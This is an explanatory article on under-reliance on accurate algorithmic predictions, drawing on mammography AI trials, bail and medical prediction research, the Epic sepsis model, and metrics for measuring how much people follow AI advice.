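# Under-reliance on accurate algorithmic predictions and the harms of distrusting them

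## What does it mean to under-rely on an accurate prediction?

Under-reliance on an algorithmic prediction means giving it less influence on a decision than its accuracy and the stakes warrant. An algorithmic prediction is an estimate of an unknown fact or future event that is computed from data, whether by a simple formula or a large AI model. It may concern a tumour, next month's sales or the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. People often disregard such estimates, and when the estimate was the better guide, they lose the benefit of using it. The opposite error, over-reliance, means giving a prediction too much influence.

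In a breast screening experiment by radiologists in Strasbourg, for example, an AI program marked a woman's mammograms with a box around a cancer in her right breast and another box in her left breast, where there was no cancer. A second radiologist reviewed the images with both boxes displayed and dismissed the correct one. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, counted 13 such dismissals in 1,760 readings. No patient was harmed, because the radiologists were rereading old images.

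Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, saw the same thing on a larger scale with old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, where two specialists normally read each mammogram. The researchers replaced the second specialist with an AI tool from Google. Pairs of specialists then made the final decision wherever the tool's result differed from the first reader's (at one of the two centres, they also reviewed the cases that both had flagged). Among 45,602 women, the tool flagged 93 with cancer whom the specialists then decided not to call back. Doctors had found 13 of those 93 cancers in the original screening. Another 28 were found through symptoms before the next appointment, and 52 at the next round of screening three years later.

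### Four combinations

A prediction can be accurate or inaccurate, and the person who receives it can trust it or distrust it.

| | The user trusts it | The user distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate prediction** | The decision improves | The user forgoes the improvement: under-reliance |
| **Inaccurate prediction** | The user takes over the error: over-reliance | The user avoids the error |

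Acting on AI warnings has helped doctors find cancers in breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a case from a Swedish trial in which an AI program flagged a 55-year-old woman's mammogram that both radiologists had passed as normal. A consensus meeting called her back, and doctors found a 9-millimetre invasive cancer that had already spread to a lymph node. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany's screening programme accepted 1,077 of the AI warnings they were shown, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

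Trusting a wrong prediction can be just as consequential. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Distrusting the system would have saved the ship. Distrust of wrong predictions is also common and useful. In the British mammogram study, the tool flagged 3,124 women who had no cancer, and the specialists overruled it on 2,307 of them.

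Under-reliance falls in the top right cell of the table. The table is a simplification, since accuracy and reliance both come in degrees. But it shows why we learn little from counting how often people reject algorithmic predictions unless we separate the good predictions from the bad.

### Three ways to waste a good prediction

The most complete form of under-reliance is never adopting the system. Lee and See give an example from the 1980s, when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. Refusal on this scale is hard to study because it leaves no list of rejected predictions to compare with outcomes. People can also fail to adopt a system without distrusting it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists failure to notice an automated alternative as one cause.

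A person who uses a system can still override it by deciding against its recommendation in a particular case, as the specialists in the mammogram studies did. Because overriding is selective, it can produce better results than accepting every recommendation or refusing them all, if the person picks the right cases.

The remaining form of under-reliance is giving a prediction some weight but too little, which is easy to miss because the person seems to be using the prediction. Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats, a forecasting program predicts 200, and the manager orders 120. If 200 was much the better estimate, the manager has lost most of the benefit of consulting the program. Some adjustment to the program's estimate may well be sensible, because the manager might know something about coats that the program does not, and a blend of two imperfect estimates is often more accurate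 than either.

### Misuse, disuse and the matching of trust to reliability

The vocabulary for these errors is older than modern AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, reviewed research on how people work with automation, a broad term that takes in autopilots and alarms as well as software that predicts. They divided the subject into four:

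- *Use* is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions.
- *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation.
- *Abuse* is a fault of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

The concept of under-reliance developed from disuse, and later writers often treat the two as synonyms. Parasuraman and Riley thought that false alarms commonly caused disuse, and that these often arose because designers forgot how rare the dangerous condition was. In the British mammogram figures, for example, the tool wrongly flagged about 7% of the women without cancer, but those women outnumbered the women with cancer by 62 to 1. Even if the tool had caught all 723 cancers, it would have produced more than four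 false flags for every correct one. Anyone who uses such a tool for long will learn, rightly, that most of its flags are wrong. This is partly why Parasuraman and Riley's fourth category, abuse, matters. They held that abuse by designers and managers can push operators into disuse, so under-reliance is not always the user's fault.

In 2004, Lee and See explained the same division in terms of trust, which they defined as an attitude, the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Their account centers on *calibration*, or how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. They called trust that exceeds the system's capabilities *overtrust*, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them *distrust*, which may lead to disuse. On this view, it would be a mistake to encourage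 more trust in algorithms that perform poorly.

Calibration on average is not enough, and Lee and See added two refinements. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. The readers in the British study showed some specificity. When the researchers asked 21 of them where the tool was unreliable, 12 said that it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits), and 12 named cases in which the woman had earlier mammograms. The second complaint was well founded, because the tool did not analyse earlier images.

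### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Reliance is whether a person follows, adjusts or rejects a prediction. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also separate reliance from trust, and note that the relationship between the two is not linear. Lee and See explain why with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems they have doubts about when they want to save time or reduce their workload.

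A rejected prediction is weak evidence of distrust. In the Strasbourg experiment, the researchers told the second radiologist whether the first reading came from a human or the AI in half of the cases, and hid the source in the other half. Boxes from both sources looked alike. Radiologists dismissed 13 correct AI marks, six of them in cases where the source was hidden. Dislike of AI probably doesn't explain those six, unless the radiologists guessed the source. Yet the same radiologists dismissed no correct marks made by a human colleague. Sossavi and colleagues suggest possible reasons including faint tumours, boxes of the wrong size, and fatigue from false alarms.

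The Swedish trial raises the same difficulty. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that the consensus meeting called back 14.2% of the women flagged only by a radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Among the women called back, 22% of the AI's group had cancer, against 3.4% of the radiologist's. The lower callback rate for the AI's group may reflect prejudice against the AI, but the researchers cautioned, as AuntMinnie reported, that the AI might be picking up signs that a radiologist finds harder to see. The record is the same whether a doctor looks where the AI points and sees nothing or does not look at all.

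Questionnaires have the opposite weakness because they measure attitudes rather than actions. By the end of the British study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. That answer doesn't show what any of them did with a given mammogram, when they could only call the woman back or not.

### More accurate than what?

Whether an accurate prediction is worth following depends on how well the person would do without it. A forecast that is right 70% of the time is worth following for someone who would be right 60% of the time alone and, other things being equal, worth ignoring for someone who would be right 80% of the time. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem one would solve better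 unaided. By the same comparison, under-reliance is rejecting advice on a problem one would solve worse unaided.

By that standard, the Strasbourg program was not clearly worth following. It found cancers about as often as the human first readers did, but it correctly cleared only 71.5% of healthy cases, compared with their 84.5%. The program's overall accuracy was 74.0% on its own and 80.8% after the second radiologists reviewed its marks. They rejected 13 of its correct detections, but their decisions were still more accurate overall than the program's. Researchers who want to show that people wrongly reject a system therefore first have to show that the system is more accurate than the people, which takes some care.

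The prediction must also be accurate about the outcome that matters. In the British study, the tool counted as right about a woman if she turned out to have cancer within the following 39 months. The researchers could compare the tool's boxes with the true site of the cancer for 84 of the 93 overruled women, and in 36 of these cases the tool had marked the wrong place. A specialist who studied the marked spot in one of those 36 cases and found it harmless was right about that spot, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere or soon would.

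A prediction can also be right while the action attached to it is wrong. Scientific American described a nurse named Hart, whose hospital's AI system raised an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient with failing kidneys. Under the hospital's protocol, the alert led to an order for fluids, which Hart thought could harm a patient with that condition. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the charge nurse told Hart to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart objected to the treatment because of the patient's kidneys, and the alert may still have been correct about sepsis.

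### Why one rejected warning proves little

People deciding whether to follow a prediction don't yet know whether it is right. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on a thyroid scan to be harmless, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and exposing the patient to harm if the tool was right. If a cancer appears a year later, the override will look like a blunder, even though it may have been the best decision given what the doctor could know at the time.

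A fairer test is to look at all the similar decisions together. The British specialists overruled the tool and sent home 2,400 women, of whom 93, or about one in 26, had cancer or would develop it within the follow-up period. Among the women whom the specialists and the tool together called back, the figure was one in five, so the specialists were sorting well. Whether a one in 26 chance was enough to call a woman back depends on how one weighs an earlier diagnosis against many needless and frightening hospital visits. The definition of under-reliance should therefore include the stakes as well as accuracy.

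The specialists also had *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. About three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the specialists could see and the tool did not use. In about two thirds of those cases, the specialists said the earlier images had affected their decision. An unchanged spot is usually a reassuring sign, so this was a reasonable basis for overruling the tool, though it may have misled them in these women. The tool also gave them little evidence to weigh against the earlier images. It computed a score for each box but did not display it, so a box that barely crossed the threshold looked the same as one far above it.

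The best candidates for true under-reliance are the cases of 24 women in whom the tool marked only the cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence scores and better explanations might have helped the specialists catch some of these cancers. But these cases don't establish under-reliance, because most of the healthy women whom the tool flagged also had only one mark. To show that the specialists were wrong to dismiss such a mark, we would need to know how often similar marks turn out to be cancer and whether the specialists could have told which ones were.

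## How do we know that the algorithm was the better guide?

Researchers have compared algorithms with people on the same cases for nearly a century, and for much of that time the algorithms were formulas a clerk could work out on paper.

### Formulas against experts

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists, making their own forecasts, were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided,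 while the count produced a forecast for every offender.

The gap was larger in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. A 30-item scale correctly predicted the result of treatment for roughly 81% of 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff. Many of the items were themselves vague clinical impressions, so much of the scale's advantage probably came from how it added them up.

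In the 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl contrasted clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. Meehl had found about 20 studies that compared the two. Grove and Meehl later judged that the rule did at least as well as the expert in every one.

The best-known count of how formulas fared against human judges covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with judges ranging from novices to medical subspecialists. Grove and Meehl counted a win when one side's lead was at least as large as the difference between getting 50% and 60% of cases right. Formulas won 64 studies (47%), the human judges won eight (6%), and the other 64 were roughly ties. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full analysis, found that formulas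 were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

If anything, the comparison gave the experts an advantage. In most of the studies they had all of the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more than they did. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' college grades after reading a thick file on each student and interviewing them. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record was about as accurate for women and more accurate for men. Grove and Meehl found that neither training nor experience made much difference to how well experts did against formulas. They attributed the eight studies in which experts did better to chance and the experts' extra information, because those studies had no field or profession in common.

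In 72 of the 136 studies, including the ties, experts who ignored the formula would have given up little or no accuracy. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula, since formulas are usually cheaper, but ties don't show that under-reliance reduces accuracy.

### Why a simple formula can beat an expert

The formulas in these studies were mostly linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past outcomes. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested weights chosen in other ways and compared several versions of the model with human judges in five studies. The figures below are average correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

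| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
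| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Researchers fitted a formula to imitate each judge's predictions, then used it in the judge's place. They used no data on the true outcomes to fit it, yet on average it predicted them more accurately than the judges did in all five studies. This is probably because the formula applies the judge's usual weights every time, while a person gives the same fact more weight on some days than on others.

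The judges' weights were also poor. Random weights did about as well as the weights inferred from the judges, as long as each pushed the prediction in the right direction, and equal weights did better than both. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features, and then rated the disease's overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the features they had recorded did.

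Formulas also leave out vivid details that would distract a person. Dawes cites evidence that one memorable case often sways people more than statistics from many cases, and Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively badly when the data included interviews. Ignoring nearly all the available information can even improve predictions. When 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better.

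Dawes's conclusion applies when the expert and the formula use the same information and someone can code that information for the formula. An expert who has noticed something that nobody coded could still predict better. The formulas that outperformed experts were also often weak predictors. A correlation of .48 with professors' ratings leaves more than three quarters of the variation in those ratings unexplained.

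Dawes could compare the professors' ratings with the admissions committee's original scores for only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee's scale had changed from year to year. The data also include only students the university admitted. If the committee correctly rejected applicants who would have struggled, those successes are missing, and the correlation of .19 understates the committee's skill.

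### Selective labels

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are the known outcomes against which researchers check predictions, and they are selective when earlier human decisions determined which outcomes anyone could see. Bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether an arrested person awaits trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether that person will come back to court. Suppose we want to know whether a program would have chosen better:

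1. The judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and jails 30.
2. The program, working from the same defendants' records, would also jail 30, but it agrees with the judge about only 15 of them.
3. The judge released 15 people whom the program would have jailed. Court records show whether they came back.
4. The judge jailed 15 people whom the program would have released. They had no chance to miss a court date, so no record can show whether the program was right about them.

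We can safely assume that these last 15 would have behaved like released defendants of the same age with similar charges and criminal histories only if the judge had no useful private information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) gives the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo, which a judge can see but a program working from records cannot. If judges jail people partly because of real warning signs like these, the assumption makes the program look better than it is.

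In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that the standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail, even when the judge has no private information. If judges jail every defendant of a certain type, for example, there are no released defendants of that type to learn from.

Researchers can at least work out how much they don't know. In the example, perhaps all 15 would have missed court, in which case the program would have made 15 mistakes that the judge avoided. Or perhaps all 15 would have come back, in which case the judge made 15 mistakes that the program would have avoided. If both mistakes are equally bad, the gap between the best and worst cases for the program is 30 mistakes per 100 defendants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*,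 gives the general formula:

width of the uncertainty = (1 + *ℓ*) × *P*

Here *P* is the share of people whom the human detained and the algorithm would have released, and *ℓ* is how harmful it is to wrongly detain someone relative to wrongly releasing them. With *P* at 15% and *ℓ* at 1, the range is 0.30 wide. Comparing two groups of human decision-makers can narrow the range, because one group may release people whom the other would have detained. It can't remove the uncertainty entirely without further assumptions.

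The missing outcomes can mislead judges as well as researchers. A judge can find out that a released defendant failed to appear, but never that a jailed one would have appeared. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* warns that this may push decision-makers to be harsher.

### Learning from lenient judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) recovered some of the missing outcomes. They studied several hundred thousand bail decisions in New York City, where a defendant's judge depends largely on who is on duty. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, but lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would jail, and court records show what those people did next.

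Suppose that lenient judges jail 20 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges jail 30. Kleinberg and colleagues start with the 80 defendants whom the lenient judges released and have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest to jail. This brings the total jailed to 30, the same as under the stricter judges. Because the outcomes of all 80 are on record, the researchers can estimate how much crime the algorithm's ten detentions would have prevented. They found that it was more than the stricter judges prevented with their extra detentions.

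They then simulated what would happen if the algorithm made the decisions across the city. Crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or the number jailed could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the one risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The citywide figures depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The comparison of lenient and strict judges supports those estimates, except for defendants whom even the most lenient judges would jail.

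The judges erred partly by releasing very risky defendants. They released nearly half of those whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that imitated the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges, as Dawes's imitations had. This suggests that what judges notice in the courtroom distracts them more than it helps.

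A judge might still have aims that the algorithm does not account for, such as preventing violence in particular or sparing a parent from jail. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such aims and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) tested more generally whether accurate predictions could explain a judge's decisions under any plausible priorities and any private information.

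The test compares two groups of defendants, A and B, who are alike in whatever might affect the judge's priorities but differ in something that matters only as evidence of risk. Suppose that 40% of the people the judge released from group A failed to appear in court, and that at most 30% of those the judge jailed from group B would have done so. (Releases by more lenient judges help to establish that upper limit.) A judge strict enough to jail the people from group B should not have released the riskier people from group A, so the judge must have misread the risks. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes like this. Replacing judges with an algorithm improved on existing decisions where such mistakes occurred, but this does not show that the algorithm should decide every case.

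None of this shows that the tools courts use are better than judges. Kleinberg and colleagues used a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, whereas Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most tools in use are closer to Burgess's count. In a randomised trial of one of these simpler tools, Ben-Michael and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025) found that its recommendations alone would have sorted defendants less well than the judges did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence comparing algorithms with judges as mixed.

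Even untrained people sometimes match a commercial tool. Dressel and Farid gave 400 online volunteers short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. The volunteers were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a widely used risk tool, was right 65%. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a repeat of the experiment with nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other sets of cases, and the gap was especially wide when the volunteers, like judges, got no immediate feedback on their answers.

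### Which patients should doctors test for heart attack?

Medicine has the same problem in a milder form. A test for blocked heart arteries shows who needed treatment, but only among the patients whom doctors chose to test. Unlike a jailed defendant, an untested patient can still have the bad outcome, and hospital records will often show it.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained an algorithm on records of emergency department visits to predict the risk of heart attack, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk, and those tests rarely found anything worth treating. They also left untested many high-risk patients, many of whom had heart attacks or died soon afterwards. These outcomes suggest that the doctors didn't have reassuring information about those patients that the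 algorithm lacked.

The researchers also compared shifts, since some emergency teams order more tests than others and patients don't choose their team. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing did better. This is stronger evidence than the prediction alone, because it suggests that acting on the prediction would have helped. The doctors' mistakes also fit the older research on formulas. Doctors thought about risk too simply and gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain.

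### Simulated patients

When researchers use cases with known answers, no outcomes are missing. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that *Science* published in October. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

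These are large differences. MAI-DxO was wrong on 17% of the hard cases, so at most 17% could be cases that a physician got right and it got wrong. If both sides faced the same cases, MAI-DxO was the correct one in at least 79% of the cases where only one of them was right. A generalist who routinely dismissed its diagnoses on cases like these would be making a serious mistake.

Results from published cases and simulated patients may not hold for real patients. Medical journals publish cases because they are puzzling, while most people who visit a doctor have something ordinary or nothing serious, so we can't tell from a system's success on hard cases how often it would alarm healthy people. Simulated patients consist of information that someone has already recorded, so doctors have much less chance to notice something by looking. Generalists would also normally call in a specialist for a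 baffling patient. Finally, we can't conclude from correct diagnoses in a simulation that patients would live longer or that doctors would use the system well.

### When the claimed accuracy is wrong

Developers' figures can make an algorithm look better than it will be in use. The simplest measure, the percentage of correct predictions, can be high even for a useless program. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a program that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time.

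Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect algorithm has an AUC of 1. One review of six American pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. An algorithm with a good AUC ranks people well, but its percentages can still be wrong. For example, people given a 10% risk might have the outcome 30% of the time. Few studies of criminal justice tools check whether the percentages are right.

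An algorithm can also predict the wrong thing accurately. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health systems used it to choose patients for extra care, and it predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program gave Black patients lower scores than their medical needs warranted.

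More data doesn't necessarily help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* considers programs that predict arrest as a stand-in for crime. Adding a person's neighbourhood may improve predictions of arrest, because police patrol some areas more heavily, but worsen predictions of crime. Checking the program against more arrest records would not reveal this problem. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about medical records, and says that finding such errors almost always requires experts in the field.

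The sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, had several of these faults. Epic built the model with data from three health systems and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a thorough test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

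The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients, so an alert less than doubled the odds. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it correctly flagged, and it identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom they had not treated promptly. Doctors at this hospital therefore had good reason to pay little attention to the alerts.

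Part of the problem was that Epic's developers had used billing codes to decide which past patients counted as having sepsis. The model also drew on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so its predictions largely repeated what they had begun to think. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test when sepsis is suspected.

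Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the Michigan hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was producing spurious alerts.

Epic objected that Wong and colleagues had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The company later revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The Michigan results justify distrust of the original model, but a hospital with the new version would need to test that version separately.

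## How is under-reliance measured?

To measure how much an algorithm's predictions change people's decisions, most researchers use a design from psychology called the *judge-advisor system*. The "judge", who can be anyone with a decision to make, answers a question alone, receives advice, and then answers again. The difference between the two answers shows how much the advice influenced the judge.

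### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who adopts it scores 1, and someone who moves halfway towards it scores 0.5. The shop manager expected to sell 100 coats, saw a forecast of 200 and ordered 120. If the order was the manager's new estimate, the manager gave the forecast a weight of 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. Rebholz (2023) writes the same relationship as a weighted average, which here makes the final figure 20% forecast and 80% first guess.

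Whether 0.2 is too low depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Suppose that neither the manager nor the program tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The weight that gives the smallest average squared error is then:

best weight = manager's average squared error ÷ (manager's average squared error + program's average squared error)

If the manager's guesses are typically off by 40 coats and the program's by 20, the best weight to give the program is 1,600 ÷ 2,000, or 0.8. A manager who gave it a weight of 0.2 would reduce the typical error from 40 coats to about 32, while a weight of 0.8 would reduce it to about 18. If the errors were reversed, 0.2 would be the best weight.

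Researchers can avoid working out the best weight by giving people identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a person, and comparing how much weight they give it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the weight of advice in this way, and its title refers to giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. People who show algorithm appreciation can still under-rely on algorithms. For example, someone who gives algorithms a weight of 0.4 and people 0.3 is under-relying on algorithms if the best weight for them is 0.8.

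An average weight can also hide differences between people. It is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway to the advice, or if half the group adopts it fully and the other half ignores it. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed the data from Logg and colleagues, separating whether people used the advice from how far they moved towards it. The preference for algorithms came from people's willingness to use the advice, not from how they averaged it with their own estimate.

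The formula fails when the first guess is close to the advice. A manager who expects to sell 199 coats, sees a forecast of 200 and settles on 205 has a weight of advice of 6, which is meaningless. If the guess and the forecast are the same, the weight is undefined. Rebholz uses regression to estimate the weight from many judgements together, which gives these near-agreements less influence.

### A hundred yes-or-no decisions

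A doctor can't call a patient back 20% of the way. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count cases instead. Suppose that a person and an algorithm each judge the same 100 cases, with these results:

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right at first** | 60 | 10 |
| **Person wrong at first** | 25 | 5 |

Working alone, the person is right in 70 cases and the algorithm in 85. They disagree in 35. After seeing the algorithm's answers, the person keeps every answer they agreed on and switches to the algorithm's answer in 21 (60%) of the disagreements, chosen at random because the person has no idea which ones to switch in. On average, 15 of the switches are to a right answer and six to a wrong one, and the person is right in four of the 14 disagreements where they don't switch. Adding the 60 cases where both are right gives a final score of 60 + 15 + 4 = 79, which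 is better than the person's 70 but worse than the algorithm's 85.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define two measures of how much people follow advice. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final decisions that match the algorithm's, here 86%. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the algorithm's answer, here 60%. The agreement fraction is higher because it includes 65 cases in which the person had already chosen the same answer alone. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, measures like these describe how people rely on advice but don't show whether that reliance is appropriate.

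Sorting the person's 21 errors by type can be misleading. In 11, the person accepted wrong advice (the five cases where both were wrong from the start, plus six bad switches), and in the other ten, the person rejected right advice. A manager who saw these figures might conclude that over-reliance is the slightly bigger problem and tell staff to be more sceptical, even though the person would have scored 85 by always following the algorithm.

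This contradiction occurs in real experiments. According to Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, people using AI often do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. But when researchers classify the errors, they find that most came from accepting wrong advice. This traditional way of counting errors is still common. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used it, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance, and only eight reported one of under-reliance.

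In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) describe under-reliance as following an algorithm less often than it is right. The person in the example follows the algorithm in 86 cases and it is right in 85, so this definition also points to slight over-reliance. This matches the earlier result because the gap between the two figures always equals the number of times the person accepted wrong advice minus the number of times they rejected right advice, here 11 − 10.

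Schoeffer and colleagues mainly argue that we can learn little about how well people decide from how often they follow an algorithm. If we knew only that the algorithm was right in 85 cases and the person overrode it in 14, the person could have been right in anywhere from 71 cases, if every override was a mistake, to 99, if every override was correct.

A very high override rate does prove a loss of accuracy, though. If an algorithm is right in 85 of 100 cases, at most 15 overrides can be correct. Anyone who overrides it more than 30 times must therefore make more bad overrides than good ones and end up less accurate than the algorithm.

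### Schemmer's four outcomes

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out the cases in which the person's first answer already matched the algorithm's. When the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the algorithm. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an algorithm that talks someone into a mistake and one that merely repeats a mistake the person had already made. The remaining cases have four possible outcomes:

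| Outcome | First answer | Advice | What the person does | Cases in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI reliance | Wrong | Right | Switches | 15 |
| Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Wrong | Right | Doesn't switch | 10 |
| Correct self-reliance | Right | Wrong | Doesn't switch | 4 |
| Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) | Right | Wrong | Switches | 6 |

With the five cases that neither side got right excluded, there are now six cases of over-reliance and ten of under-reliance, which reverses the traditional result.

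Schemmer and colleagues turn the four outcomes into two ratios:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance) = 15 ÷ 25 = 60%

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance) = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

Both ratios would be 100% for someone who always knew whom to believe. They also work when there are more than two possible answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) used them in an experiment where people decided whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. In a task like that, the person and the algorithm can disagree and both be wrong, and the ratios leave those cases out too.

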